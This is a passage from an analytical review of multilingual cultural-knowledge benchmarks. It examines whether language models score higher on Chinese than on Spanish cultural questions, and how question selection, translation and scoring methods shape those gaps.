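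| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 51.1 / 23.8 (+27.3) | 48.9 / 41.0 (+7.9) |
| Llama 4 Maverick* | 5.6 / 8.2 (−2.6) | 13.4 / 13.9 (−0.5) |

Chinese scores are higher than Spanish scores in 10 of the 14 rows in the original languages, and the average Chinese lead across all 14 is 10.7 points. The sets are small, so the margin of error is wide, often 10 to 13 points either way. Six of the Chinese leads exceed it: those of Gemini, both settings of Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and both versions of DeepSeek-R1. Spanish leads in the other four rows, but only GPT-4.1's lead exceeds the margin of error. The three o3 rows are settings or variants of one model, so they shouldn't count as three separate confirmations.

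The cultural category has the widest gap. On average, Chinese leads Spanish by 4.6 points in mathematics and 3.2 points in grammar, while Spanish leads by 0.6 in wordplay. Scale AI describes Spanish as the hardest of the three languages overall, which is true of the average but not of every category or model. These scores are no longer those of the best models, which have since reached about 65 percent on the leaderboard for Scale AI's *MultiNRC*. The leaderboard does not break results down by language.

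### What remains after translation

For the original DeepSeek-R1, most of the gap remains when the questions are translated into English. It shrinks from 39 points to about 28, because the Chinese score falls by 8 points and the Spanish one rises by 4. For the May 2025 version, translation hardly affects the Chinese score but raises the Spanish score by 17 points, from 23.8 to 41.0, which is 21 more correct answers out of 122. The remaining gap of about 8 points is within the margin of error.

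The newer version seems to contain information relevant to the Spanish questions that it often doesn't use when it answers in Spanish. The original version shows less sign of this. Generalising from either would be risky, since Gemini's scores hardly change and Claude Opus 4's gap narrows mostly because its Chinese score falls. Across all 14 rows, the average gap falls from 10.7 points to 8.7, and Chinese is still ahead in 10.

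The English versions may not be exactly as hard as the originals. Annotators were told to carry over the logic of a question rather than its literal words, and some translations add explanations that can help a model recognise the subject. One mentions the Malvinas and adds "Falkland" in brackets, although this addition is unlikely to make much difference.

If the gap remains after the questions are translated into English, the query language alone can't explain it. The models may know less about Spanish-speaking cultures, or the Spanish questions may be harder, which translation wouldn't change.

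### How the selection of questions affects the scores

Fabbri and colleagues wanted a difficult test, so they kept a question only if at least three of five models failed it. The five were Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick. At most two of them could be right on any question that survived. If kᵢ is the number of these models that answered question i correctly, and N is the number of questions kept, their average score is

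(k₁ + k₂ + … + k_N) / 5N ≤ 2N / 5N = 40 percent.

This limit applies to each language separately, however well the models know the culture. One model can score above 40 percent only if the others score lower. The limit is exact only for the answers used in the selection. It is approximate for the scores in the table, which may come from new answers and perhaps from slightly different versions or settings.

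The five models average 31.6 percent in Chinese and 21.3 percent in Spanish. Gemini and the original DeepSeek-R1 are both strong in Chinese, answering 55 and 48 of the 90 questions correctly. Those add up to 13 more than 90, so both models must have been right on at least 13 of the same questions. A question that both got right during the selection could be kept only if the other three models all failed it. In Spanish, DeepSeek-R1 got only 17 of 122 right, so this can have happened far less often.

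An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose two of the five models answer 80 percent of the Chinese candidate questions and 40 percent of the Spanish ones correctly, while the other three answer 40 percent correctly in both languages. Suppose also that each model succeeds or fails independently of the others. The scores on the surviving questions are then as follows.

| | All candidate questions, Chinese / Spanish | Questions kept, Chinese / Spanish |
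|---|---|---|
| The two models that are stronger in Chinese | 80 / 40 (+40) | 63 / 28 (+35) |
| The three other models | 40 / 40 (0) | 16 / 28 (−12) |

The three other models are equally good in both languages, but the selection alone makes them appear 12 points worse in Chinese. Three of the four reversals in the actual results belong to the models in this position: o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. Their reversals are only 3 to 4 points, and without the selection the three models could well have scored higher in Chinese.

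If those three models were instead better in Spanish than in Chinese, the selection would lower the Spanish scores of Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 and make their gaps look too wide. The share of candidate questions discarded in each language would roughly show how strong these effects were, but Fabbri and colleagues give only the final counts. In the invented example, the selection removes 62 percent of the Chinese questions and 32 percent of the Spanish ones.

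*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) proves that when a panel of models votes on which questions to keep, a model's own vote can never raise its score on those questions, provided the same answers are used for voting and scoring. Li measured how much a model's vote lowered its score by replacing the model on the panel with an outsider. The penalty was about 4 points on a coding test and 6.5 on a general-knowledge test when eight models voted, and about 8 to 10 points on both when four voted. When Li scored the models on answers to differently formatted prompts, which had not been used as votes, about a third of the penalty remained on the coding test.

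GPT-4.1's reversal is harder to explain this way, because GPT-4.1 was not one of the five. It shares a developer with o4-mini, and Li found that a panel dominated by one family of models also lowers the scores of related models outside the panel. But that effect averaged only 0.66 points, far less than GPT-4.1's 13.7. GPT-4.1 may simply be better on the Spanish questions.

The models that did not vote are better evidence of a general Chinese lead. Eight of their rows remain if we also leave out the newer DeepSeek-R1, which is closely related to a voter, and all eight are from OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinese leads in seven of them, and the average gap is 9.0 points. That is close to the average for the full table, so the selection probably didn't create the lead. But most of that average gap comes from the three Claude rows, and Chinese leads only slightly for the o3 models and GPT-4o.

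Favoring questions that models fail has another drawback, which Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) described in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered four English datasets with each of 18 models in turn. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter, and a model usually fell several places when the filter used the same base model. In the two datasets where they could check, people had also disagreed more about the right answers to the examples that remained.

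A published question from MultiNRC shows how this might happen. The speaker's grandfather was born exactly ten years before Argentina retook the Malvinas, and the speaker was born "30 years later" on the day that commemorates the war's veterans. The task is to find the day of the week on which the speaker was born. The landing was on 2 April 1982, so the grandfather was born in 1972. Counting 30 years from his birth gives 2 April 2002, and the official answer is Tuesday. But a reader could also count 30 years from the landing, which gives Monday, 2 April 2012. Models that chose this second reading would be marked wrong, which would make the question more likely to be kept. Two rounds of review by native speakers should have removed the worst cases, but if more such questions remained in Spanish than in Chinese, they would widen the gap.

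### Why the tests disagree in English

The two tests' results differ most on which culture models know better when tested on both in English. Models score higher on Spanish culture in all 11 rows of *CultureScope*, but higher on Chinese culture in 10 of 14 rows of MultiNRC. The choice of models can't fully explain this, because DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o took both tests and their leads also switch from Spanish to Chinese culture. DeepSeek-R1 scores 1 point higher on Spanish culture in *CultureScope* and 28 points higher on Chinese culture in MultiNRC. GPT-4o goes from a 10-point Spanish lead to a 4-point Chinese lead.

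The two tests differ most obviously in where their English questions come from. Those in MultiNRC are translations, so they keep whatever made the originals hard. *CultureScope* gets its English questions from a separate search, and the Spanish lead may only mean that this search produced easier questions about Spain than about China.

The tests also test different kinds of knowledge. Many of the *CultureScope* questions only require the model to recognise a fact that appears near the top of a Google search, which models have probably seen many times. MultiNRC removes questions that most of its five models can answer, which probably eliminates much of what is widely known. The remaining questions need several steps, and a model that knows the holiday can still get the date wrong. So both results could be right. Models may know the basics of Spanish culture better, from English text, but know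 more of the obscure details of Chinese culture. The Spanish questions in *CultureScope* are also mostly about Spain, while those in MultiNRC include Latin America, so the two tests don't cover quite the same culture.

Translating the Spanish and Chinese questions of *CultureScope* into English would be an easy way to tell these explanations apart. If Spanish culture still led, the more likely reason would be the kind of knowledge, and if the lead disappeared, it would be the separate English questions.

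The tests agree much more closely in the local languages, where the comparison can also include SAGE. Without explanations in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1's gap is 15 points in SAGE, 21 in *CultureScope* and 39 in MultiNRC. GPT-4o's gap is 1, 1 and 2 points. Only these two models have results for all three tests. Two smaller models, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, have results for both SAGE and *CultureScope*, but they are less consistent. The models scored 3 and 4 points higher in Spanish in SAGE, but 9 and 13 points higher in Chinese in *CultureScope*.

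On each test, DeepSeek-R1's gap is at least 14 points wider than GPT-4o's. Both models answered the same questions, so question difficulty can't easily explain the difference. Harder Spanish questions would lower both models' Spanish scores, though not necessarily by the same number of points. At least part of DeepSeek-R1's gap must therefore come from the model.

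## Does the order hold for newer models, more languages and tests without cultural content?

Chinese scores are usually higher than Spanish ones in two further tests, a quiz about everyday life and a word game. In the quiz, however, the gap depends on which Chinese-speaking and Spanish-speaking places the questions are about, and it sometimes clearly reverses. A system built on GPT-5.2, the newest model in these results, did better on Ecuador than on Taiwan. The evidence from questions without cultural content is more limited, and it doesn't rule out a general weakness in Spanish.

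### How far the choice of questions moves a score

For *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) collected 500 local questions in each of 31 languages, starting from the most visited Wikipedia pages in each language between 2016 and 2021. Annotators rated each topic from 1 (such as a local radio station) to 5 (such as a world-famous footballer), and topics above 3 were dropped. Native speakers then wrote questions with a single short answer. Two other people answered each question, and it was kept only if both their answers matched the writer's.

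The test is hard, partly because an answer counts only if it exactly matches one on the list. The best of the 11 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, averaged 34.4 percent, just ahead of Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. Each of these three scored at least 34 points higher in its best language than in its worst. Spanish, French and English were among the easier languages. The paper shows scores for individual languages in charts without numbers, so it doesn't give the gap between Chinese and Spanish in points.

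A model's score in a language can depend a lot on where the questions come from. Hupkes and Bogoychev collected local questions in 31 languages and also had people translate the English ones into the other 30. When the translated questions replaced the local ones, the largest change in any one language was 22 points for GPT-4o, 21 for Gemini and 17 for Llama. The rises and falls nearly cancelled out, so the average across languages moved by less than a point, and the ranking of the models stayed the same.

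The ranking of the languages changed with the questions. For Gemini, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.54, where 1 would mean the same order. Changing the questions can therefore create or erase a gap as large as most of the gaps between Chinese and Spanish. On the local questions, Tagalog came second of 31 languages, probably because its questions were simpler.

China has blocked the Chinese edition of Wikipedia on the mainland since 2015, so the edition's most visited pages probably reflect the interests of readers in Taiwan, Hong Kong and elsewhere.

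### Everyday life in six places

The BLEnD test avoids some of these problems by asking the same questions about everyday life in every country, such as when people have dinner or what schoolchildren eat as a snack. At least five local people answer each question, and their answers form the answer key. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that used an extended version of the test and drew final entries from 62 teams.

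The original version, public since 2024, covers China, Spain and Mexico, and the extension adds Singapore, Taiwan and Ecuador. The new sets are more trustworthy because some models may have been trained on the old ones. The team king001 scored 100 percent on China, 99.6 on Spain and 99.8 on Mexico, but averaged 59.5 on the new sets.

The table gives the percentage of correct short answers for two baseline models and eight teams. All the questions about Singapore and Taiwan were in Chinese, and those about Ecuador were in Spanish. The last two columns subtract the Ecuador score.

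| System | Singapore | Taiwan | Ecuador | Singapore − Ecuador | Taiwan − Ecuador |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80.8 | 63.4 | 53.2 | +27.6 | +10.2 |
| Qwen3 | 73.8 | 57.0 | 55.4 | +18.4 | +1.6 |
| king001 | 78.0 | 62.2 | 69.8 | +8.2 | −7.6 |
| K-NLPers | 74.4 | 60.4 | 51.4 | +23.0 | +9.0 |
| GUIR | 72.2 | 61.2 | 63.0 | +9.2 | −1.8 |
| LocuPrompt | 64.6 | 29.2 | 54.6 | +10.0 | −25.4 |
| wangkongqiang | 77.6 | 63.0 | 59.6 | +18.0 | +3.4 |
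| Agentic | 50.2 | 34.6 | 26.8 | +23.4 | +7.8 |
| qinchihongye | 72.8 | 64.8 | 66.8 | +6.0 | −2.0 |
| rustycoder | 77.4 | 66.8 | 55.6 | +21.8 | +11.2 |

Every system did better on Singapore than on Ecuador. Six systems did better on Taiwan, in Chinese, than on Ecuador, in Spanish, and four did worse. The scores are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests 500 questions per set and a margin of error of about 6 points for the difference between two scores. By that standard, four systems clearly did better on Taiwan and two on Ecuador.

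Singapore's high scores probably depend more on the country being tested than on the use of Chinese. GPT-4.1 scored 85.2 on Singapore in English, 80.8 in Chinese, 76.6 in Malay and 65.2 in Tamil. Even its Tamil score on Singapore is higher than its Chinese score on Taiwan. Much of what people write about Singapore is in English, and the models seem able to use some of that information in other languages.

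LocuPrompt's reversal is probably an artefact of translation and scoring. The team answered the questions in English and then translated the answers. Singapore uses simplified Chinese characters, while Taiwan uses traditional ones. If the translations were in simplified characters, the scoring program, which looks for exact matches, would have rejected many correct answers about Taiwan.

The reversal for king001 is harder to dismiss. This team gave GPT-5.2 passages about the region in question, retrieved from a collection of documents. Its system scored about the same as GPT-4.1 on Taiwan but 16.6 points higher on Ecuador in Spanish. In English, GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher on Ecuador, with 61.2 against 58.6. GPT-4.1 therefore seems to know at least as much about Ecuador, but it is worse at giving the expected answer in Spanish.

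Vocabulary may be part of the reason. A model that writes *palomitas* for popcorn, as people do in Spain, could be marked wrong if the answer key has the Ecuadorian word *canguil*. Annotators listed synonyms, but no list is complete. Ousidhoum and colleagues describe a check in Persian in which human markers rated a system 18 points higher than the scoring program had. If the program takes more points off correct answers in one language than in the other, the measured gap between Chinese and Spanish will be off by the difference.

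GPT-4.1 has one of the largest Chinese leads here, but it was the only model with a clear Spanish lead in MultiNRC. A model's stronger language can change from test to test, so a single test can't establish a stable order even for one model.

### China against Spain and Mexico

If we exclude near-perfect scores and a few entries that seem to have failed technically, seven teams remain in the older sets. They average 71.7 percent on China in Chinese, 67.5 percent on Spain in Spanish and 62.1 percent on Mexico in Spanish. All seven scored higher on China than on Mexico, and five scored higher on China than on Spain.

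Six of these teams also answered in English. Compared with their English scores, they averaged 10 points higher on China in Chinese and 13 points higher on Spain in Spanish. The gain in Spanish is the opposite of what *CultureScope* found, and it suggests that Spanish is not always a handicap. In English, all six scored higher on China than on Spain, by an average of 5.9 points. The average gap was 3.0 points when they answered about each country in its own language.

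These figures are weaker evidence than those from the new sets. A model trained on some of the public answers would score too high, though not necessarily 100 percent, and the effect could differ between languages. But the comparison of countries is cleaner than in SAGE or MultiNRC, because the questions are the same.

The test format can also reverse the order of two countries. The competition had a multiple-choice track, with all questions in English and wrong options taken from other countries' answers. The winning team, GUIR, scored 98.7 percent on Ecuador and 93.7 on Singapore. When its system had to produce short answers in English, it scored 57.4 on Ecuador and 79.8 on Singapore. Choosing the Ecuadorian answer from four options is evidently far easier than producing it.

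### A word game with a Chinese lead

*Think Globally, Group Locally* (Guerra-Solano, Li and Li, 2025) tested models on a game based on the *New York Times* puzzle Connections. The model must sort 16 words into four groups of four, each with a common theme. Some themes are cultural, such as characters from *Don Quixote* or the Five Classics of Confucianism, and others are general, such as aquatic animals.

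Native speakers created 48 groups in Spanish and 80 in Chinese. The researchers combined these at random into hundreds of games and also had them translated into English. The F1 score includes credit for partly correct groups. If a model always forms groups of four, as the rules require, F1 is the share of words it puts in the right group.

Each cell gives the Chinese score, the Spanish score and the difference in percentage points.

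| Model | Original language | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.927 / 0.828 (+9.9) | 0.836 / 0.855 (−1.9) |
| GPT-4 | 0.971 / 0.892 (+7.9) | 0.935 / 0.920 (+1.5) |
| Llama3-8B | 0.631 / 0.676 (−4.5) | 0.849 / 0.743 (+10.6) |
| Llama3.1-70B | 0.954 / 0.830 (+12.4) | 0.944 / 0.860 (+8.4) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.771 / 0.565 (+20.6) | 0.825 / 0.677 (+14.8) |
| Aya-8B | 0.884 / 0.745 (+13.9) | 0.843 / 0.794 (+4.9) |

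Chinese leads for five of the six models, and the average lead across all six is 10 points. Translation into English reduces the average lead to 6.4 points, so much of it remains, as in MultiNRC.

The mix of themes explains very little of this lead. Cultural groups make up 56 percent of the Spanish set and 44 percent of the Chinese one, and Guerra-Solano and colleagues found that models scored between 3 and 9 points lower on cultural groups. The 12.5-percentage-point difference would therefore lower the Spanish score by only about 0.4 to 1.1 points.

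The Chinese writing system may explain more. Many Chinese tree names end in the character for "tree", and words on other themes also share characters, so a model can sometimes group them by their written form. Translation removes these clues. That would fit the results for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which lost 9 points on the Chinese games when they were translated into English and gained 3 on the Spanish ones. But three of the other models lost much less on the Chinese games, and Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B gained.

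The small number of groups is a further weakness. There are hundreds of games, but the Spanish ones all reuse the same 48 groups, so a few badly chosen themes would lower the score in many games.

### Newer models

The models in the word game date from 2024 or earlier, and most of those in the earlier tests date from 2025 or earlier. Overall scores have since risen considerably. By mid-2026, eight models on Fabbri and colleagues' MultiNRC leaderboard had passed o3-pro, the best model in July 2025. The top three scored 65.2, 64.7 and 62.3 percent, compared with 49.0 percent for o3-pro.

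These figures combine results across French, Spanish and Chinese and all four question types. A model could reach 65 percent by scoring the same in each language, or by scoring 75 in Chinese, 65 in French and 55 in Spanish if the sets were the same size. A breakdown for the new models would be especially useful because they were not used to choose which questions to keep.

Another recent test, *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), includes both languages but would be a poor basis for comparing them. Native speakers worked on the Chinese questions, but the Spanish annotator was a Chinese national who had studied Spanish for eight years. The researchers also gathered material about other countries by searching Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network, in Chinese. Such posts may show what Chinese visitors notice about a country rather than what its residents know. The Spanish questions therefore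 wouldn't be equivalent to the Chinese ones, and could be easier or harder.

### Questions without cultural content

A general weakness in Spanish should also show up on questions without cultural content. *The Masked Advantage* includes such questions as a control for Chinese but not for Spanish.

*Global PIQA* (2025), since updated with models from 2026, has two sets of common-sense questions. The first has 100 questions per language, written separately in each language, and about 60 percent of them are culturally specific. The second, available in 131 language varieties, has 103 questions about things like the properties of objects, translated from English and checked by native speakers. In Lingala, a Central African language, the best model scored 92 percent on the general questions and only 72 percent on the local ones, which suggests that a lack of cultural knowledge was the main problem.

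The paper reports averages for groups of languages, and the scores for individual languages are in an online repository. The best open-weight model in the paper, Google's Gemma 4 31B, averaged 91.0 percent on the general questions in high-resource languages, a group that includes both Chinese and Spanish. It averaged 88.1 percent in European languages and more than 85 percent in East Asian ones. A severe weakness in Spanish would be surprising given these averages, but they cover too many languages to show whether the model does at least as well in Spanish as in Chinese.

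Even the individual scores could only reveal a fairly large difference. With the same questions in two languages, only those that a model gets right in one language and wrong in the other matter. If b questions are right only in Chinese, c only in Spanish, and n is the total, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

Suppose a model gets six of the 103 questions right only in Chinese and three only in Spanish. Chinese then leads by 2.9 points, with a margin of error of 5.7 points. The test could detect a 15-point gap but not a 3-point gap.

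Another problem with the local questions is that many in one of the Spanish contributions are about Catalan-speaking communities. A native speaker of Catalan and Spanish wrote that contribution in Catalan, then corrected a machine translation into Spanish. It is a legitimate test of knowledge about life in part of Spain, but a low score on it would be weak evidence of how well a model knows the Spanish-speaking world as a whole.

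Translated tests of general knowledge and mathematics could provide larger samples, but developers have not always published their models' scores on them. Hupkes and Bogoychev looked at the release documents of six model families in early 2025 and found that Google reported no multilingual scores for Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Anthropic reported only one multilingual test for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a set of translated mathematics problems. Tests translated from English also favour Spanish somewhat, because Spanish is closer to English than Chinese is in vocabulary and grammar, so less may be lost in translation. Equal scores in Spanish and Chinese would therefore be weaker evidence of equal ability than they seem.

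The indirect evidence is mixed on whether models are weaker in Spanish generally. In MultiNRC, Chinese was ahead on grammar but not on wordplay, and in the word game it was ahead with many themes that aren't cultural. A general weakness in Spanish could help explain these results. But the BLEnD teams gained at least as much from moving into Spanish as from moving into Chinese. When the local questions in *MultiLoKo* were translated into English, Bengali rose from 26th to fourth among the languages, which suggests that models had struggled with Bengali itself. Spanish was already near the top before translation, so there is little sign of a similar problem.

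### The pattern across tests

The table shows how many models, settings or teams scored higher in Chinese, and the average gap in points. All scores are for questions in the local language. The BLEnD rows share Chinese or Spanish scores, so their results are not independent.

| Test | Year | Systems | Chinese ahead | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, no explanation | 2025 | GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen, LLaMA | 3 of 7 | 0 |
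| *CultureScope* | 2025 | GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama, PolyLM | 10 of 11 | +8.7 |
| MultiNRC, cultural questions | 2025 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta | 10 of 14 | +10.7 |
| Word game | 2025 | GPT, Llama, Mistral, Aya | 5 of 6 | +10.0 |
| BLEnD, China and Spain | 2026 | Competition teams | 5 of 7 | +4.2 |
| BLEnD, China and Mexico | 2026 | Competition teams | 7 of 7 | +9.7 |
| BLEnD, Singapore and Ecuador | 2026 | GPT-4.1, Qwen3, teams | 10 of 10 | +16.6 |
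| BLEnD, Taiwan and Ecuador | 2026 | GPT-4.1, Qwen3, teams | 6 of 10 | +0.6 |

Chinese leads more often than Spanish, and Spanish doesn't lead on average in any test. But the size of the gap depends on the places compared as much as on the languages. The last two rows use the same systems and the same Spanish scores, yet the gap shrinks from 16.6 points to almost nothing when Taiwan replaces Singapore. Even without LocuPrompt's doubtful score, Taiwan leads Ecuador by only 3.5 points.

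## Is the shortfall in Spanish one of language or of cultural knowledge?

A model can score lower on a Spanish cultural test than on a Chinese one for several reasons, and the two scores alone are not enough to tell which applies. The Spanish questions may be harder. The model may handle Spanish less well, which would lower its score on any subject. It may have learned the relevant facts from English text and fail to recall them when asked in Spanish, or it may never have learned them.

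*The Masked Advantage* is the most systematic attempt to separate such causes. It covers 13 languages and 79 models, and borrows a method from educational testing for comparing pupils who took different exams.

### The Rasch model

The Rasch model gives every test-taker an ability, θ, and every question a difficulty, b. The probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

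P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50 percent. When ability is one unit higher, it is 73 percent, and when it is two units higher, 88 percent. These units are log-odds, because the formula can also be written as

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b.

Log-odds make it easier to compare tests of different difficulty. If a model's ability rises by 0.48 log-odds, a score of 50 percent becomes 62 percent, but one of 90 percent becomes only 94 percent. In percentage points, the first improvement looks three times as large.

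Nobody can observe ability or difficulty directly, so a program starts with rough values for both and adjusts them until the predicted probabilities fit the answers as well as possible. These probabilities depend only on the difference θ − b, so adding the same number to every ability and difficulty would not change them. The researchers therefore fixed the average difficulty at zero.

They also gave each question a single difficulty, whatever language it was in, and gave each model a separate ability for each language and type of question. For one question in Chinese and English, the difference in log-odds is then

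(θ_Chinese − b) − (θ_English − b) = θ_Chinese − θ_English.

The difficulty cancels out, so a hard set of questions can't by itself make a model look weak in Chinese.

### Three gaps

For each language, the researchers used one set of questions that require no local knowledge and another that does. The 2,058 culture-free questions come from Global-MMLU, a multilingual version of an English general-knowledge test. The cultural questions come from regional tests written in the local language. There are 1,000 of them for Chinese. The models answered both sets in English and in the local language, which gives three gaps:

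- **Culture-free gap:** ability in the local language minus ability in English, on culture-free questions.
- **Cultural gap:** the same difference on cultural questions.
- **Knowledge-access gap:** the cultural gap minus the culture-free gap.

The culture-free gap measures the model's proficiency in a language relative to English. The cultural gap includes the same difference in proficiency, plus any advantage the local language has in retrieving local knowledge. Subtracting the culture-free gap from the cultural gap should leave only that advantage.

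For Chinese, the average culture-free gap is −0.44 and the average cultural gap is +0.48, so the knowledge-access gap is

0.48 − (−0.44) = +0.92.

A model that gets half of a set of questions right in English would get 39 percent of them right in Chinese if they were culture-free and 62 percent if they were about Chinese culture.

The table gives the average gaps in log-odds. The groups follow the study's resource levels, from lowest to highest. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

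| Languages | Culture-free gap | Cultural gap | Knowledge-access gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | +0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | +0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | +0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | +0.77 |
| Chinese alone | −0.44 | +0.48 | +0.92 |
| French alone | −0.37 | +0.42 | +0.79 |

On culture-free questions, no model did better in the local language than in English. On cultural questions the results were mixed, but the knowledge-access gap was positive in 98 percent of model-language combinations. In Telugu, raw scores on local culture are lower than in English, so asking in English may be good practical advice. The decomposition suggests that the reason is the models' weak Telugu rather than a lack of local knowledge in Telugu.

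The culture-free gap correlates strongly with resource level across the 13 languages (0.84), but the knowledge-access gap does not (−0.30). More text in a language seems to make models better at that language without making it relatively better for accessing local knowledge.

### What Spanish would add

The study's 13 languages did not include Spanish. The closest to it was French. If the results for Spanish are like those for French, models have slightly less trouble with Spanish than with Chinese, and they usually do better on questions about Spanish-speaking cultures in Spanish than in English. But the French result is based on only 139 cultural questions, and results for French are weak evidence of how much text about Bolivia, for example, was in a model's training data.

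Global-MMLU already exists in Spanish, but the comparison also needs a large set of native-authored questions with carefully checked English translations. A strongly negative culture-free gap would then suggest that models are weak in Spanish. If that gap were about the same as for Chinese but the knowledge-access gap were much smaller, models would be handling Spanish well enough but gaining less from it when they need local knowledge.

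Neither result would show whether models know less about Spanish-speaking cultures than about China, because the knowledge-access gap compares how well a model can use the same knowledge in two languages. If a model learned more about Bolivia and its ability rose equally in Spanish and English, the gap wouldn't change.

The Rasch model can't show whether the Chinese and Spanish cultural sets are equally hard, because they would have no questions in common. If models did badly on the Spanish set, the data would fit equally well whether the questions were hard or the models' ability was low. There would be a stronger case for treating the sets as equally hard if people in China and Bolivia with similar schooling got the same share of their own country's questions right.

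### Is a translated question equally hard?

Difficulty cancels out only if translation leaves it unchanged. The researchers had native speakers rate the English translations of the cultural questions and kept only those with the top rating. Of the translations from Chinese, 2.4 percent received the lowest rating. This filter removes mistranslations, but a faithful translation can still be harder than the original. A question that quotes half a line of a famous poem may be easy in Chinese, because the model has seen the whole line many times, but hard in English, because the poem has been translated in many different ways.

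The design makes this problem worse, since the two sets were translated in opposite directions. The culture-free questions were originally in English, and the cultural ones were originally in the local language. Let P be the true difference in proficiency, K the true advantage in knowledge access, and t the loss from asking a question in translation. Then

culture-free gap = P − t,

cultural gap = P + K + t,

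knowledge-access gap = K + 2t.

Any loss from translation therefore counts twice, both times in favour of the local language. So does any advantage a model gains from having seen the original version of a public test, but not the translation, during training.

The value of t would have to be 0.46 to explain the whole Chinese figure of +0.92. That would lower a score of 70 percent to 60 percent in each direction, which seems a lot for translations of this quality. A drop from 70 to 67 percent is easier to believe, and would reduce the knowledge-access gap from 0.92 to about 0.64. The advantage of Chinese is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain, and translation loss may fully explain some of the smaller gaps in other languages.

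In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), Dhar, Peng and Søgaard tested the assumption of equal difficulty on 400 Global-MMLU questions per language, with 103 models of under 20 billion parameters. They used the questions with the most stable difficulty to remove the overall difference between each language and English, then checked which other questions were still easier or harder than in English. Difficulty had shifted significantly for 21.0 percent of the questions in Spanish, 26.1 percent in Chinese and 69.1 percent in Swahili.

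Ignoring direction, the average shift was 1.05 log-odds in Spanish and 1.42 in Chinese, both larger than the Chinese knowledge-access gap of 0.92. Questions that became easier and questions that became harder both raise these averages, although they would offset each other in a total score. Estimation error also raises the averages, however many questions are included. If shifts of the Chinese size were random, they would typically move the signed average by only about 0.06 over 1,000 questions, or about 0.15 over 139 questions, as in French.

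A shift in difficulty in the same direction on every question would be a more serious problem. The method can't detect one, because adjusting for the overall difference between languages also removes any loss that all the translations share. Dhar and colleagues therefore show that many individual questions differ in difficulty between languages, but they don't show whether difficulty differs on average.

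It is also unclear whether cultural questions would shift more than others. The order of questions from easy to hard was more similar across languages in science than in other subjects, and Dhar and colleagues conclude that culturally situated questions are less stable. But the share of questions with a significant shift was highest in science, technology and mathematics, at 45.1 percent, and lowest in the humanities, at 23.5 percent.

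### The limits of multiple choice

All the questions in *The Masked Advantage* are multiple-choice, so models can get some right by guessing. Guessing alone gets a quarter of four-option questions right on average, and the Rasch model doesn't correct for this. Suppose a model can answer 40 percent of the questions in Chinese and 20 percent in English without guessing, and guesses the rest. It will score about 55 and 40 percent. The gap in log-odds is 0.98 without guessing but only 0.61 with it. Guessing distorts low scores the most, so it can affect the cultural and culture-free sets differently. *The Masked Advantage* excludes models that scored 35 percent or less on any set, which limits the distortion but doesn't remove it.

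The other reason is that choosing an answer is easier than producing one, as team GUIR's scores on Ecuador showed. A model with mediocre Spanish may recognise the right option and still fail to produce the word an Ecuadorian would use. The researchers did not prompt for step-by-step reasoning, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length before they answer.

### When the local language helps

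Ying and colleagues asked for short answers, which avoids both problems. Chinese had an 8.8-point advantage on questions about China, and Indonesian beat English by 15.7 points on questions about Indonesia. They attribute the slightly negative result for Persian to models such as Bloomz-7B, which had little or no Persian training data. They don't report a corresponding average for Spain.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows the pattern in miniature:

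| | About the United States | About China |
|---|---|---|
| Asked in English | 83 | 70 |
| Asked in Chinese | 82 | 76 |

Switching from English to Chinese lowers the model's score by 1 point on questions about the United States and raises it by 6 points on questions about China. Subtracting as before gives an advantage of 7 points. This figure combines the benefit of Chinese for Chinese culture with the benefit of English for American culture, because questions about the United States also depend on culture.

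Translation could also inflate this result. People in China supplied the accepted answers about China, which were then translated into English. A model's correct English answer may use a different name for a dish or a school than the list does.

Lin and colleagues found a similar advantage on *CulturALL*, their test of practical tasks such as planning a trip. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 44.48 percent of the 2,610 questions correctly with the original prompts and 36.40 percent with English translations. With that many questions, a difference of 8 points is far too large to be chance. But it comes from one model and pools 14 languages, so the advantage in Spanish could be much smaller or absent. The model could also search the web. A prompt in Vietnamese may lead to Vietnamese web pages, so some of the 8 points may reflect better search results rather than better recall.

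The true advantage of the local language could be a little larger than 8 points because of how Lin and colleagues revised the questions in *CulturALL*. They used three other models to find questions that were too easy, and human annotators then made those questions harder where they could. If those models were tested on the original-language versions, questions that happened to be difficult in that language were more likely to stay unchanged.

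### When it doesn't

Other results show less benefit from using the local language. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked four leading models to estimate how people in different societies rate behaviour such as flirting at a party or eating on a bus. They compared the estimates with survey results on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. For 16 societies, including China and Mexico, they also asked the questions in the language of the survey, which reduced the average error by only 0.02 to 0.11 points, depending on the model.

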